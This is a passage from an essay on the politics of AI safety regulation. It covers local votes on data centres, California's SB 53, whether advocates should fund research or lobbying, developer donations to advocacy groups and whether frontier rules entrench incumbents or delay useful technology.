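Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. These votes show that a campaign against AI companies can win almost anywhere, but they give safety advocates little direct control over developers. If a city keeps a data centre out, the developer can build it elsewhere and train the same model. Californian cities also can't set their own rules on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 overrides them.

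### Research, compromise or a halt?

Advocates disagree about whether the field spends too much on research and too little on politics. Those who want more political work argue that the field already understands the basic problem, which is that developers would bear only part of the harm they might cause. They say audits and whistleblower protections would help under almost any theory of AI risk, so waiting for better theories wastes time. Tax law may also lead donors to favour research, because gifts for research are deductible and research does not count towards a charity's lobbying limit.

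SB 53 is the best evidence that policy research works. Its predecessor, SB 1047, failed despite organised supporters and large majorities, whereas SB 53 became law with the help of a policy report. But the report would have changed little without sponsors ready to turn it into a bill.

Groups disagree more sharply over what to ask for. Those that negotiate over bills accept modest rules because such rules can pass, and because a law creates officials and records that later laws can use. Those that want a halt reply that disclosure doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and that weak laws let politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. The nonprofits' November suit takes the second approach, asking a judge to freeze the capabilities of five companies' models.

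An organisation can support narrower rules and also call for a ban. The Future of Life Institute (2025) called SB 53 a landmark, and in the same month it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Calling for a ban can help advocates who are negotiating narrower rules by making an audit requirement look moderate, but it can also hurt them if legislators come to suspect that every reporting rule is a step towards a ban.

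Money from developers complicates the negotiators' position. Brad Carson leads both ARI and Public First, whose nonprofit depends heavily on donations from Anthropic. The money has evidently not stopped ARI from arguing for stronger rules than SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. But Anthropic has also circulated its own, weaker federal bill, and a group that relies on the company's donations may find it harder to oppose that bill.

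### Would their rules protect the largest companies?

Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, according to Gage. The reasoning behind the first claim is sound, because many compliance costs are fixed. If frameworks, reports and audits cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.04% for one earning $13 billion, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2025. Anthropic already does much of what the state laws require, so it gives up little by supporting them and may gain if competitors have to catch up.

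The revenue thresholds in the frontier laws limit this effect. A licensing system would be more likely to protect incumbents, since they could afford to wait for approval and might help to write the tests. Leading the Future, which argues that regulation protects incumbents, counts the president of OpenAI among its main donors, and he would have little reason to oppose rules that clearly entrenched the company.

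The other objection is that safety rules delay useful technology. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 cites critics who argued that the evidence of danger was too limited and that early rules could stifle innovation. Delay does harm people. For example, if a better model would bring forward a cancer drug by three months, holding the model back for three months would deprive patients of the drug during that time.

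Encode answers with a comparison to seatbelts, which let people drive both fast and safely. The comparison is slightly too generous to the current proposals, because engineers had crash data showing that seatbelts worked, while nobody has comparable data on safety frameworks or audits. But the laws passed so far should delay very little, because they don't require anyone to wait for approval. The objection is much stronger against a licence, and strongest against the freeze that the four nonprofits want, which would hold back new models' useful abilities along with the dangerous ones.
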